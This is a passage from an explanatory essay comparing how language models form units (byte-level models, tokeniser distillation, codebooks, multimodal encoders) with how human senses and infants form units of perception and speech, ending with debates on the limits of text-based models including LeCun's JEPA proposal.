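Bolmo reads and writes only bytes, but it still uses a vocabulary fitted to data. It looks up embeddings for the old tokens, and its large network first learned from BPE-tokenised text. The smaller Bolmo's vocabulary derives from the list that OpenAI fitted mostly to code. Minixhofer and colleagues say a larger encoder could match the model's performance without the token embeddings, but the model would then be less efficient.

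### Teaching bytes with a token model

*Breaking the Token Ceiling* (Marathe, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method, distillation, to transfer knowledge from tokens to bytes. A small model (the student) learns to match the probabilities that a larger one (the teacher) gives to every possible continuation. The students are standard networks that run in full on every byte, without grouping bytes into chunks.

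The teacher, Llama 3 8B, predicts tokens, so the researchers first have to convert its probabilities for the student, which processes bytes. Suppose the text is "Tiramisu" and the teacher has processed "T" and "iram". It assigns a probability of 0.5 to the token "isu", and 0.125 each to "isk" and "is". The researchers have to use these probabilities to work out what the student should predict after the bytes "i" and "s".

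| Next symbol | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| u | 0.80 | 0.667 |
| k | 0.20 | 0.167 |
| End of token | (not available) | 0.167 |

The first method ignores "is", because finding what follows it would require running the teacher again. It divides the remaining probability between "u" and "k", so the result is approximate. The second method adds an end marker after every token in the text, which gives "is" a continuation of its own and makes the conversion exact. The markers also make sequences longer and raise the computation for the same text by about 31%.

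Marathe and colleagues trained students with and without a teacher on up to a trillion bytes. All had 1.28 billion parameters in their layers, but the token students had 1.81 billion in total because of their larger tables. With little computation, the token students were clearly better. Their scores then levelled off while those of the byte-level students kept rising. The researchers fitted curves to the results and extended them to estimate the best average score that each kind of student could ever reach on six tests, in per cent:

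| Student | Ordinary training | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| Bytes | 51.2 | 50.5 |
| Bytes with end markers | 51.6 | 52.4 |

These predictions extend far beyond the data. The researchers estimate that the best byte-level student would have to train on about 5.5 trillion bytes to reach the token student's limit of 48.4%, more than five times as much as any student in the study trained on. If the curves are right, switching to bytes matters more than distillation, and distillation slightly lowers the limit when the conversion is approximate.

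Marathe and colleagues also say that the byte-level student needs only a sixth of the training text. This follows from comparing the two students at equal computation. The byte-level student with end markers uses 6.3 times as much computation as the token student on the same text, so with equal computation it processes about a sixth as much text. Needing less text is an advantage if good text is scarce and computation is not. The extra computation is a disadvantage once the model is in use, because every answer takes more steps. henry (2026), in *Meta新研究：字节模型蒸馏后，天花板破了*, a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, points out that the study does not compare the models at equal computation in use.

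The results fit those of Gigant and colleagues. Tokens let a model read more text for the same computation, which helps most early in training, while bytes make it use more computation on each sentence. Marathe and colleagues think this extra computation is also why the end markers help. The markers may also help because they show the student where Llama 3's tokens begin. Gigant and colleagues found that this information alone improves a byte-level model. Either way, the student with the highest predicted score reads text that a fitted tokeniser has already divided.

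### What people still design

Gigant et al. and Minixhofer et al. object to calling byte-level models "tokeniser-free", because UTF-8 is a tokeniser with a vocabulary of 256 bytes. H-Net learns where chunks end, but UTF-8 fixes which bytes stand for each letter, and the designers set the target average chunk length in bytes. A chunk of 4.8 bytes holds almost five English letters but fewer than two Hindi ones. A multilingual model's router could learn to make longer chunks in Hindi, since the target applies only to the average. In the Chinese H-Net, chunks averaged 5.8 bytes, or about two characters.

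The architecture also influences the boundaries. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the Mamba-2 layers in the encoder and decoder with Transformer layers, H-Net split the same text into shorter chunks and predicted it less well, despite using more computation. The router's formula is also based on the assumption that useful boundaries fall where neighbouring lists of numbers differ. A version that evaluated each byte separately trained less steadily and produced boundaries that were harder to interpret.

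Designers therefore set the alphabet, the approximate length of the chunks and the method of comparison, and training determines where each boundary falls. Minixhofer and colleagues point to proposals for replacing UTF-8 as the alphabet with units that do not favour the Latin script, but designers would still define those units in advance.

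## How people and machines form units from raw signals

Even a model that learns its own chunks starts from bytes, whose meaning a committee fixed. People likewise build their units from signals whose form they did not choose. Their sense organs turn light and sound into electrical signals, a step that biologists call transduction, and the brain receives only those signals.

### What the eye and ear pass on

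Colour vision in daylight depends on three types of cone cell at the back of the eye, which respond most strongly to long, medium and short wavelengths. The light from a single point can mix hundreds of wavelengths, but the cones reduce it to three strengths of response. Mixtures that produce the same three responses look identical, and people cannot learn to tell them apart.

The signals then pass through bipolar cells to ganglion cells, and then through a relay station to the visual cortex, as *The mechanism of human color vision and potential implanted devices* describes. The long fibres of the ganglion cells form the optic nerve. *Reconciling Color Vision Models With Midget Ganglion Cell Receptive Fields* gives six to seven million cones per eye but only about a million nerve fibres. Towards the edge of the retina, the light-sensitive layer, many cones share one ganglion cell, so detail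 is lost that no later stage recovers. In the fovea, the small central area that people point at what they look at, there are about three ganglion cells for each cone.

The ear also has a fixed layout. A human ear has about 3,500 inner hair cells and 12,000 outer ones, according to *Noise-Induced Hearing Loss*. They line the cochlea, a spiral tube that responds to high frequencies at one end and low frequencies at the other, so a cell's position determines which pitches it detects. *Noise-induced and age-related hearing loss* describes how vibration opens channels in the cell, which then releases a chemical that triggers the nerve fibres. About 28,000 fibres carry the signal to the brain as electrical pulses, or spikes. *Toward a neuromorphic microphone* notes that these spikes, unlike a microphone's output, are hard to turn back into sound.

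A text tokeniser can restore every byte of its input, whereas the eye and ear permanently discard much of the signal they receive.

Evolution seems to have fitted the senses to the world much as BPE fits a vocabulary to a corpus. *Functional Assessment of Magno, Parvo and Konio-Cellular Pathways* describes a calculation of the most efficient way to compress cone responses to natural surroundings. The most efficient code has one component for brightness and others for differences between cone types. These components match the responses of three kinds of ganglion cell.

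The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that little neural wiring comes from experience. The human retina has many millions of neurons but only about 100 types, and a cell's type determines its connections, so a change to one gene can alter the circuit at thousands of places at once. They also reconsider a classic experiment in which raising kittens to see only near-vertical stripes reorganised part of their visual cortex. The kittens saw a 40-degree range of orientations instead of the full 180, and describing that change takes log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This is at best a lower bound, because it measures how much the kittens' surroundings differed from normal rather than how many connections changed.

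### From a billion bits to ten

Zheng and Meister estimate how much information passes through each stage of vision. A single cone can transmit about 270 bits per second. For the optic nerve, they multiply a million fibres by 50 spikes per second and 2 bits per spike, which gives 100 million bits per second. Only strong stimuli produce that firing rate.

| Stage | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| All cones in one eye | 1,600,000,000 |
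| Optic nerve, upper limit | 100,000,000 |
| Optic nerve, natural scenes | about 9,000,000 |
| Behaviour | about 10 |

The third figure follows from measurements by Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*. They showed videos of natural scenes to guinea pig retinas and recorded from seven types of ganglion cell, which sent an average of 6 to 13 bits per second. At those rates, the animal's roughly 100,000 ganglion cells would send about 875,000 bits per second. A human eye has about ten times as many ganglion cells. The calculation treats every cell as independent, so any overlap between their signals would lower the total. *The restless brain* gives only a million bits per second for the optic nerve and 10,000 for the layer of visual cortex where the signal arrives. Estimates for the same nerve differ by a factor of 100, which matters for comparisons, such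 as LeCun's, between a child's data and a model's.

The last row of the table is surprising. A good typist types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters per second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. (The best H-Net achieved 0.715 bits per byte on English web text, which would lower the rate to about 7.) Other tasks give similar results. A memory champion learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds. The pack has 52! ≈ 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the rate was 226/12.74, or about 18 bits per second. The rate for the inspection phase of solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded is about 11.8 bits per second.

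Some entries in Zheng and Meister's own list are higher, including 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. They give 39 for speech in 17 languages but only 13 for listening to English. Part of that gap arises because the study behind the higher figure accounted for how predictable each syllable is from the one before it, but not from the rest of the sentence.

These rates count only differences that affect the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a key slightly harder adds nothing to the rate because it doesn't change the text. In The New York Times (2024), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepted the figure for conscious tasks but objected that it leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would make it vastly higher. The 10 bits are therefore a poor measure of everything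 the brain does with its input, though they do measure what people choose and remember.

Even with a generous correction, the amount of information still falls enormously between the retina and a decision. People begin with far richer signals than a text model does, but they act on a small, heavily processed selection from them, and the first stages of that processing are in place before they see anything.

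### Two minutes of nonsense words

Most of what a person learns about units comes later in the process. Speech is a good example, because fluent speakers leave no reliable pauses between words. In 1996, Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport tested whether infants could find words from statistics alone. The statistic they had in mind is the transitional probability, the chance that syllable b follows syllable a:

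TP(a → b) = count(ab) / count(a)

In "pretty baby", "ty" often follows "pre", while many different syllables can follow "ty". A drop in the probability therefore suggests a word boundary.

The researchers made up four words of three syllables, such as "bidaku", "padoti" and "golabu". A speech synthesiser then read 180 of these words in random order, in a monotone and without pauses, at 270 syllables per minute:

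bidakupadotigolabubidaku…

The only cue to word boundaries was the transitional probability between syllables. Within a word, this was 1.0 because each syllable always led to the same next one. At the end of a word, it fell to 0.33 because any of the other three words could follow.

Twenty-four 8-month-olds heard two minutes of this stream. The researchers then repeated one item at a time for as long as the infant looked at a blinking light. Some items were words from the stream, and others were "nonwords", the same syllables in an order that had never occurred. A second group of 24 had a harder test with "part-words", which joined the last syllable of one word to the first two of another. The infants had heard these sequences, but less often than the words.

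| Comparison | Familiar words | Unfamiliar items |
|---|---|---|
| Words and nonwords | 7.97 seconds | 8.85 seconds |
| Words and part-words | 6.77 seconds | 7.60 seconds |

Infants usually attend longer to what is new, so the longer times for nonwords and part-words indicate that they noticed the difference. Both gaps were under a second but statistically significant, and dozens of later studies confirmed the effect. Aslin (2017) stresses in *Statistical learning* that the infants had no instruction, reinforcement or feedback.

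The ability is present almost from birth. In *Statistical learning beyond words in human neonates*, Fló, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 67 babies between one and four days old as they heard a stream of six syllables spoken in six voices. For one group, the syllables formed two-syllable words while the voices changed at random. For the other, the voices came in fixed pairs while the syllables were random. The stream played four syllables a second, so pairs occurred twice a second, and both groups showed a matching brain rhythm of two cycles per second while hearing the paired stream.

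The babies must have separated what the voices said from who was speaking. If they had treated every combination of syllable and voice as a different sound, they would have had to track 36 sounds, and the probability of one sound following another would have been only 1/6 within pairs and 1/12 between them. Fló and colleagues also report that tamarins, rats, dogs and chicks can track such probabilities. So the method of learning is probably inherited and not specific to language, while the words are learned from what the infant hears. This is roughly how BPE works, with a rule set by people and vocabulary entries learned from the corpus.

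### Would byte-pair encoding find the same words?

BPE would build all four words in the 1996 stream in eight merges if it started from syllables and had no splitting rules. Each word occurs about 45 times, so each pair of adjacent syllables within a word also occurs about 45 times, while each pair that crosses a word boundary occurs about 15 times. Raw counts are therefore enough to explain the original result.

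A later design separates the two statistics by making some words more common than others. *Testing the limits of statistical learning for word segmentation* (Johnson and Tyler, 2010) used it with Dutch infants. The artificial language had four two-syllable words, two of which occurred 90 times each and two 45 times each. The part-words in the test spanned the boundary between the two common words.

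| Pair of syllables | count(ab) | count(a) | Transitional probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a rarer word | 45 | 45 | 1.0 |
| Across two common words | 45 | 90 | 0.5 |

Because the pair counts are equal, they would not lead BPE to complete the rarer words before joining the common words to each other. The infants, however, distinguished words from part-words. Eight-month-olds listened to words for 6.56 seconds and part-words for 7.64 seconds, while 5.5-month-olds listened for 7.44 and 8.38 seconds respectively.

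Infants therefore seem to use something like count(ab)/count(a), which adjusts for how common the first syllable is. The result doesn't identify the exact formula, because dividing by the count of the second syllable, or by both counts as the WordPiece score does, would work equally well here. BPE joins pairs, whereas a drop in transitional probability marks a place to cut, so the infants' method is more like the Byte Latent Transformer's rule of starting a chunk where the next byte is hard to predict.

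### Why statistics may not be enough for real speech

Johnson and Tyler's main result was that neither age group showed any sign of finding the words when word lengths varied. In a second artificial language, two words had two syllables and two had three, with the same probabilities within and between words as before. Eight-month-olds listened to words for 8.13 seconds and part-words for 8.31, while the younger infants listened for 7.14 and 7.03 seconds. Real languages have words of many lengths, so an ability that fails under these conditions may not explain how infants start finding words.

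Yang (2004) made a related objection using a computer model that split transcripts of English speech to children at dips in transitional probability. Only about 42% of the resulting words were real, and the model found only 23% of the words in the transcripts. The problem is that the model can never isolate a word of one syllable, and parents' speech to children is full of them ("do you see it?"). A dip needs a higher value on each side, so two neighbouring transitions can't both be dips. Yang concluded that learners also need knowledge of how their language's sounds are organised.

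Pearl and Goldwater (2010) accept that transitional probabilities are less useful in English than the 1996 study assumed, but point to an experiment with natural Italian in which 8-month-olds preferred syllable sequences with high probabilities. Mersad and Nazzi (2012), in *When Mommy Comes to the Rescue of Statistics*, gave French infants an invented language with words of different lengths. The infants picked out the words when one of them was "maman" (mummy), which they already knew.

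A familiar word also shows where its neighbours begin or end. *Beyond transitional probability computations* gives the example of "Lookhere!", where a child who knows "look" can infer that "here" is a unit, and cites a study in which 6-month-olds could do this. *The Edge Factor in Early Word Segmentation* reports that 6-month-olds also use the intonation of whole utterances to pick out words, and Johnson and Tyler mention a study in which infants coped with mixed word lengths when the speaker used the exaggerated intonation of adults talking to babies.

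Together, the studies suggest that infants can compute the statistics but rarely have to depend on them alone. Adults learned words from little more than these statistics after long exposure to unbroken speech in much larger invented languages, and they still remembered the words years later.

### Learning which sounds count

The syllables in these experiments are already categories, and infants have to learn those too. Werker and Tees (1984), in *Cross-language speech perception*, tested infants from English-speaking homes on two Hindi "t" sounds, one made with the tongue against the teeth and one with it curled back. English does not distinguish them. Nearly all the infants could hear the difference at 6 to 8 months, but few could at 10 to 12 months. Infants whose families spoke Hindi kept the ability.

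Experience can also shift the categories within minutes. In *Infant sensitivity to distributional information can affect phonetic discrimination*, Maye, Werker and Gerken (2002) played infants of 6 and 8 months a series of eight sounds that changed gradually from one consonant to another. One group mostly heard sounds near the two ends, as in a language with two categories, while another mostly heard sounds from the middle, as in a language with one. The infants received no labels, and the groups differed only in how often they heard each sound. Only the first group later distinguished the two ends.

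Johnson and Tyler point out that infants of 6 to 8 months are still learning their language's consonants, so if they already track syllables, they are counting units that are still changing. Alqahtani and colleagues named the same difficulty as an obstacle to training a vocabulary and a network together. Infants evidently overcome it, but nobody knows exactly how.

### Reading, where people also start from a fixed list

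A child learning to read English inherits 26 letters, punctuation and spaces between words from earlier generations, and has to learn what they stand for. These symbols are set in advance for the child, just as bytes are for a model.

This doesn't mean that readers divide text into the same pieces as a tokeniser. Researchers can test the question indirectly, because people spend longer on words that are hard to predict. The usual measure of difficulty is surprisal, the same cost in bits as for a token, but applied to a whole word:

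surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

Reading time rises roughly in a straight line with surprisal, so researchers can ask which model's probabilities predict the times best.

Tokens complicate the calculation. Multiplying the probabilities of a word's tokens isn't quite right for tokenisers that put the space at the start of a word. The token " is" could be the whole word or the beginning of " island". *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) shows that many linguistic studies had overlooked this and gives the correction:

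P(word) = P(its tokens) × P(a new word starts after them) / P(a new word starts before them)

Suppose " is" has a probability of 0.30, and the chance that a new word begins is 0.96 before it and 0.90 after it. The corrected probability is 0.28, and the surprisal rises from 1.74 to 1.83 bits. The difference is small for one word, but such corrections changed some measured results.

*On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics* (2024) recommends removing tokens from the analysis by summing over all tokenisations of the same characters, so that researchers can calculate the surprisal of any stretch of characters. The surprisal of some stretches predicted reading times better than the surprisal of the whole word, which makes sense because readers also see letters to the right of the word they are looking at.

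Vocabulary size also affects how well a language model predicts human reading times. *The Impact of Token Granularity on the Predictive Power of Language Model Surprisal* (2024) compared models with different vocabularies and found that 8,000 entries gave the best predictions for ordinary text. Current commercial vocabularies are about 25 times as large. But the best size depended on the material, since models with larger vocabularies, and therefore longer tokens, responded more strongly to sentences that mislead the reader at first, such as "the horse raced past the barn fell".

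In *Words, Subwords, and Morphemes*, Nair and Resnik (2023) compared BPE tokens with whole words and morphemes. Overall, surprisal from BPE tokens predicted reading times no worse than surprisal from the other two, although a closer analysis favoured morphemes for some words. These results don't show that people read in tokens, because a model's probabilities can match human expectations even if the model uses different units from people.

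### How a codebook turns signals into symbols

Sound and images have no bytes that correspond to letters, so a machine that is to treat them as tokens needs some other list of symbols. The standard solution is a codebook, a learned list of codes that each stand for a small stretch of sound or patch of image. Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) described the best-known version in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*. It is a form of vector quantisation, which means replacing a list of numbers with the nearest entry in a fixed set:

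1. An encoder network turns a piece of the signal into a list of numbers, z.
2. The program finds the code e_k that is closest to z and keeps only its number, k.
3. A decoder network tries to rebuild the original signal from e_k.
4. Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and the codes to reduce the error.

If each code is a list of two numbers, it can be plotted as a point on a plane. Suppose there are four codes and the encoder produces z = (3.2, 0.9) for a short sound.

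| Code | Position | Squared distance from z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 11.05 |
| 2 | (4, 0) | 1.45 |
| 3 | (0, 4) | 19.85 |
| 4 | (4, 4) | 10.25 |

The program stores the number 2, and the decoder receives (4, 0). If two other sounds, at (3.6, 0.3) and (4.0, 0.6), also go to code 2, the three sounds average (3.6, 0.6). Moving code 2 a tenth of the way to that average puts it at (3.96, 0.06). After many such steps, codes gather where sounds are common, so if the sounds form two clusters, each cluster tends to get its own code. The infants in Maye and colleagues' study behaved as though they had done something similar.

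Choosing the nearest code poses the same problem for training as H-Net's all-or-nothing boundaries do. The designers' solution is to pretend during training that the choice didn't happen. They take the correction that the decoder calculates for e_k and apply it to z. The full loss for an input x and its reconstruction x̂ is:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖sg(z) − e_k‖² + β ‖z − sg(e_k)‖²

Here sg means "treat as constant". The second term therefore pulls the code towards the encoder's output, and the third pulls the output towards the code, with a weight β of 0.25 in the paper. (In practice, a moving average like the one in the example often replaces the second term.)

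Designers choose how many codes a codebook has and how much signal each code covers, and training determines what each code represents. Some codes may go almost untrained, like the text token "SolidGoldMagikarp". A code that starts far from all the data may never be the nearest match for any input, so training never updates it and it stays unused.

### Units from raw speech

Van den Oord and colleagues trained such a system on recordings of speech, without any text, and gave it 128 codes. They then matched each code to whichever of 41 English speech sounds it most often coincided with. This mapping identified the sound correctly 49.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for random codes. The system had learned units that resemble speech sounds without being given labels for those sounds.

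HuBERT, which Hsu, Bolte and colleagues introduced in 2021, reaches better units by predicting speech instead of rebuilding it:

1. A standard clustering program sorts short frames of sound into 100 groups by their basic acoustic properties.
2. A network hears speech with some stretches hidden and learns to predict the group of each hidden frame.
3. The program sorts the frames again, this time by the network's internal lists of numbers, into 500 groups.
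4. The network trains again on the new groups.

The first groups are crude, but the network has to learn how sounds follow one another to predict them, so the second set of groups is better. HuBERT produces 50 units a second, several for each consonant or vowel, and the same speech sound can get different units depending on the sounds around it. In the same year, Lakhotia, Kharitonov and colleagues trained language models on such units in *On Generative Spoken Language Modeling from Raw Audio*. The models produced new speech without being trained on text.

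These experiments mostly use clean recordings such as audiobooks, which raises the same doubt as the invented languages in infant studies. In *Modeling early phonetic acquisition from child-centered audio data*, Lavechin, de Seyssel and colleagues (2024) trained a predictive model on recordings from microphones that children wore at home. When trained on audiobooks, the model became better at the sounds of its training language than at foreign ones, as infants do. When trained on the home recordings, it did so only after the researchers made it focus on speech and ignore differences in speaker, pitch and room. They argue that infants probably have similar biases, and the newborns in the study by Fló and colleagues could ignore changes of voice.

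*Simulating Early Phonetic and Word Learning Without Linguistic Categories* (2025), by the same group, questions whether early learning needs discrete units. Its model learned from raw speech by predicting what came next. It reproduced some of how infants come to recognise sounds and words, without containing phonemes or words as separate items or explicitly cutting the speech into pieces. Clear categories may therefore be a late result of learning. If so, the usual contrast between a model that is given symbols and a child who forms them early oversimplifies how children learn.

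### How multimodal models take in images and sound

Some models that handle several kinds of input turn all of it into tokens. Meta's Chameleon (2024) encodes an image of 512 by 512 pixels as 1,024 codes from a codebook of 8,192. The image codes and text tokens share a vocabulary of 65,536 entries, so the model can generate an image the same way it generates a sentence. Each code takes 13 bits, so an image takes about 13,300 bits instead of the 6.3 million in its raw pixels. The compression loses detail, and Chameleon's developers found that their codebook was bad at reconstructing images that contain a lot of text.

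Other models take in images without using a list of symbols. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google's model scales an image to 896 by 896 pixels, and a separate vision network turns it into 256 lists of numbers. These go straight into the language model where token embeddings would go. Each list can take practically any value instead of coming from a table, so images have no fixed input vocabulary. People's words still influence what the vision network extracts, because it learned its features by matching pictures to captions and stayed frozen while the language model trained.

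Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, also from 2025, uses both methods. It takes in sound as continuous lists of numbers, one for each 80 milliseconds, and produces speech by predicting codes from several codebooks. Before the sound reaches the network, a hand-written program splits it into 128 frequency bands, roughly as the cochlea does. The bands follow the mel scale, which researchers derived from listeners' judgements of pitch.

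Using several codebooks is a way to recover detail. The first stores the nearest code, and each of the others stores part of what is left over, which in the two-number example is (3.2, 0.9) − (4, 0) = (−0.8, 0.9). Mimi, the system that the French laboratory Kyutai built for its speech model Moshi in 2024, uses eight codebooks with 2,048 codes each, 12.5 times a second:

12.5 × 8 × 11 bits = 1,100 bits per second

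That is about 28 times the 39 bits per second that Zheng and Meister list for speech. Most of the extra bits encode things that don't change the words, such as the speaker's voice and the noise in the room.

### Point by point

| | A person hearing speech | A text model with BPE | A speech model with a codebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Receptors, frequency range, probably the ability to track statistics | Bytes, splitting pattern, fitting rule, vocabulary size | Sampling rate, length of each frame, number of codes |
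| Learned | Sound categories and words | Merges, then embeddings | Codes, then their embeddings |
| When the units stop changing | Sounds change less after infancy, but new words never stop | Before the model trains | Usually before the language model trains |
| What shapes the units | Exposure, other people, results of actions | Pair counts | Errors in rebuilding or predicting the signal |

People, speech models and text models all begin with a stage that the learner cannot revise, so they have more in common than the claim about "pre-set" symbols suggests. Evolution produced the human stage, and engineers designed the other two. The first stage puts people and speech models in contact with physical events, while a text model receives only what people have already written down.

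People and machines differ more clearly in when they stop learning. Developers train a codebook jointly with its encoder and decoder, but they normally freeze it before training a language model on its codes, so for that model it is another fixed list learned from data. Human categories become harder to change, but they do not become fixed. Logan, Lively and Pisoni (1991) trained Japanese adults to hear the difference between English "r" and "l", and their accuracy rose from 78% to 86%. H-Net comes closer to this during training, but its boundary rule also stops changing once developers release the model.

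Action and feedback matter more for some kinds of learning than for others. Saffran's infants and Fló's newborns learned from speech without acting or receiving feedback. But Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-language experience in infancy*, found that 9-month-old Americans learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from twelve sessions with a live speaker, while infants who got the same material from video or audio recordings showed no measurable learning. In a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, one kitten in each pair walked around a drum and pulled the other in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Only the kittens that walked learned to guide their paws normally by sight.

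No tokeniser gets this kind of feedback. Developers reward language models for the results of their actions, for instance when a program the model wrote passes its tests. This training can change the embeddings and every layer of the network, but it does not change the merge list.

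## What follows about the limits of language-based models

People who describe a model's symbols as "pre-set" often predict that language models will hit a limit that humans don't have. At least three different arguments lead to this prediction. One is about where the symbols come from, another is about the finite list from which a model chooses its output, and a third is about the lack of any input except text. A change to a model that addresses one argument may not address the others. For example, a model that learned its own segmentation would still choose from a finite list of bytes, and a model that watched video could still use symbols that people wrote by hand.

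### Symbols that people prepared

The argument about origins is older than language models. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, complained that AI research had skipped the hardest part of thinking. They called this part high-level perception, which means making sense of raw data in terms of concepts, as when someone hears sadness in a voice or sees a threat on a chessboard. Their argument goes roughly like this:

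1. People think flexibly because they build a representation to suit each situation.
2. The programs in question start from representations that researchers coded by hand.
3. Building a representation cannot be separated from using it, even in principle, because what matters in a situation depends on what one is trying to do.
4. Such programs therefore give a distorted picture of human thought, and a separate module that supplied ready-made representations would not repair them.

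One of their targets was BACON, a program that "rediscovered" scientific laws. Kepler's third law is easy to find in figures like these:

| Planet | Distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | Period in years | Distance³ / period² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 1.00 |

But somebody has already decided that distance and period are the columns that matter. Kepler had many kinds of data and could have interpreted them in many ways, and Chalmers and colleagues thought that choosing among these was most of his achievement.

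Another target was the Structure-Mapping Engine, which finds analogies by matching two lists of statements, for instance about the solar system and the atom. The critics suspected that its developers had written the lists with the answer in mind. The developers, Forbus, Gentner and colleagues, replied in *Analogy just looks like high level perception* (1998) that the lists also contained irrelevant and misleading statements, and that other programs had produced some of them. One system used the engine to help explain why a hot brick cools in cold water. The system had no theory of heat, so it found an earlier case in which flowing liquid evened out two pressures, matched temperature to pressure and proposed a new process, heat flow. The developers agreed that building and using representations interact, but denied that this makes it pointless to study them separately.

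The critics had their own program, Copycat, which solves puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does iijjkk change to?" A natural answer is iijjll, which treats each pair of letters as a unit. Nothing marks the pairs, so Copycat has to find them itself. But it also relies on some hand-coding. *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, Burns's review of Hofstadter's book on such programs, mentions the possible criticism that their designer writes in advance the small routines that do the perceiving.

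Copycat's designers objected in 1992 to giving a program the groups, relations and relevant features, but they accepted giving it a fixed alphabet. Copycat itself gets its letters from one, and its designers chose this small artificial world because the real one was too complex.

The complaint about hand-coding mostly doesn't apply to a vocabulary fitted to data, since merges produced 99.5% of GPT-2's entries. The complaint about rigidity applies more. A tokeniser gives the word "bank" the same token or tokens in a text about rivers as in one about money, and the model cannot revise them. The tokeniser is a separate module that supplies ready-made units, and one would expect such a module to cause the kind of trouble that models have had with counting letters and adding long numbers.

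Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, distinguishes the objects that a program manipulates from the representations that carry meaning. A token is an object of the first kind and not yet a representation. In older symbolic AI, the two are the same. The symbol ELEPHANT is both, and the program would work just as well if the label were APPLE. In a neural network, a representation is a pattern across many units, and swapping the patterns of two concepts would break the system.

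In a language model, a token's number is an arbitrary label, but its embedding isn't. If an engineer swapped the embedding rows for " great" and "ikt" without also swapping their numbers, the model would treat " great" as "ikt". Later layers also adjust the embedding to its context, so "bank" is represented differently near "river" than near "loan". This is much closer to the flexible representation that Chalmers and colleagues wanted. They predicted that rigid, hand-coded representations would be a dead end, and language models are now some of the best evidence that they were right.

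The argument becomes harder to answer if it is about the corpus instead of the vocabulary:

1. Text consists of words, and people made those words by dividing the world into kinds of thing.
2. A text-only model learns from nothing else.
3. People have therefore already done the perceiving, and the model cannot get beyond what they perceived.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* argues, roughly, that a model gets around the problem of grounding without solving it, because its training text already has meaning when the model receives it. On this view, a model can't add to the connection between words and things, and can only weaken it by making things up. Harnad says in a 2026 blog post, *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*, that language models "cheat" with crib notes from countless speakers whose own words are grounded.

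The two premises are true of a text-only model, and the comparison with BACON is fair. Someone who writes that Mars takes 687 days to go round the Sun has already chosen which variables to record. But it doesn't follow that the model is confined to what writers perceived. Kepler worked largely from Tycho Brahe's observations, and every child inherits most of its words. Inherited categories confine a learner only if it can't combine them in new ways or form new ones. Models do both, and the machine-only meaning of "lack" is a small example. However, a text-only model can't make its own observations, so if everyone who wrote about a subject made the same mistake, the model can find it only through contradictions elsewhere in the text.

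### Choosing from a finite list

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, makes a different argument. He accepts that next-token prediction works well for language and says that this surprised him. His objection is to extending it to the physical world. In a published conversation, LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he reasons as follows:

1. A model trained to predict its input in full needs a probability for everything that could come next.
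2. With text this is easy, because the number of possible words is finite.
3. With video, nobody knows how to represent a useful distribution over all possible frames, and earlier frames don't contain the information needed to predict most of the details.
4. A system that is to learn how the world works should therefore predict an abstract representation that leaves those details out.

The gpt-oss models choose each token from a vocabulary of 201,088 entries, while a frame of 512 by 512 pixels with 24 bits per pixel has 2^6,291,456 possible values, a number with about 1.9 million digits.

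The number of possibilities alone doesn't settle the matter, though. The number of possible texts of 1,000 tokens has more than 5,300 digits, but language models can still write them because they choose one token at a time and never list whole texts. Models with an image codebook generate pictures the same way, and Chameleon needs 1,024 such choices for each. LeCun knows of these attempts to "tokenize the world" and says they don't work very well. His argument therefore depends mainly on the unpredictable details rather than the finite list.

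A toy example shows why such details could matter. Suppose a ball rolls past a tree. Ten pixels show the ball, and 1,000 pixels show leaves that flicker at random between black (0) and white (1). If the error is the squared difference, the best prediction for every leaf pixel is 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25 per pixel, or 250 in total, that the model can't reduce by learning. Learning about the ball can reduce the error by at most 10. An encoder that drops the leaves and keeps the ball lets the model train on the error it can reduce.

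LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA:

1. An encoder turns the present observation x into a list of numbers, s_x.
2. A predictor takes s_x and a possible action a, and predicts the list for the next observation.
3. The encoder turns the observation that actually follows, y, into its own list, s_y.
4. Training reduces the distance between the prediction and s_y.

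In its simplest form, the error is:

E = ‖Pred(s_x, a) − s_y‖²

The design can fail because an encoder that outputs zeros for every input lets the predictor achieve zero error. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) therefore adds terms to the training that favour lists with as much information about x and y as possible. Training then pushes the encoder to keep what is predictable and drop the rest.

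A model of this kind could also plan by imagining sequences of actions and choosing one that leads to a goal. LeCun says a pure language model does not search this way. Systems that generate many answers and pick the best do search, but he considers this primitive and thinks the search should be over abstract representations instead of tokens.

LeCun's position hardened little or not at all in 2026, mainly because it was already firm. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told an audience in April that current systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He added that almost none of the systems now sold as agents can predict the results of their own actions. He doesn't doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain, but he thinks that within five years researchers might at best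 be confident they are on a good path. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build world models, so he has a stake in being right.

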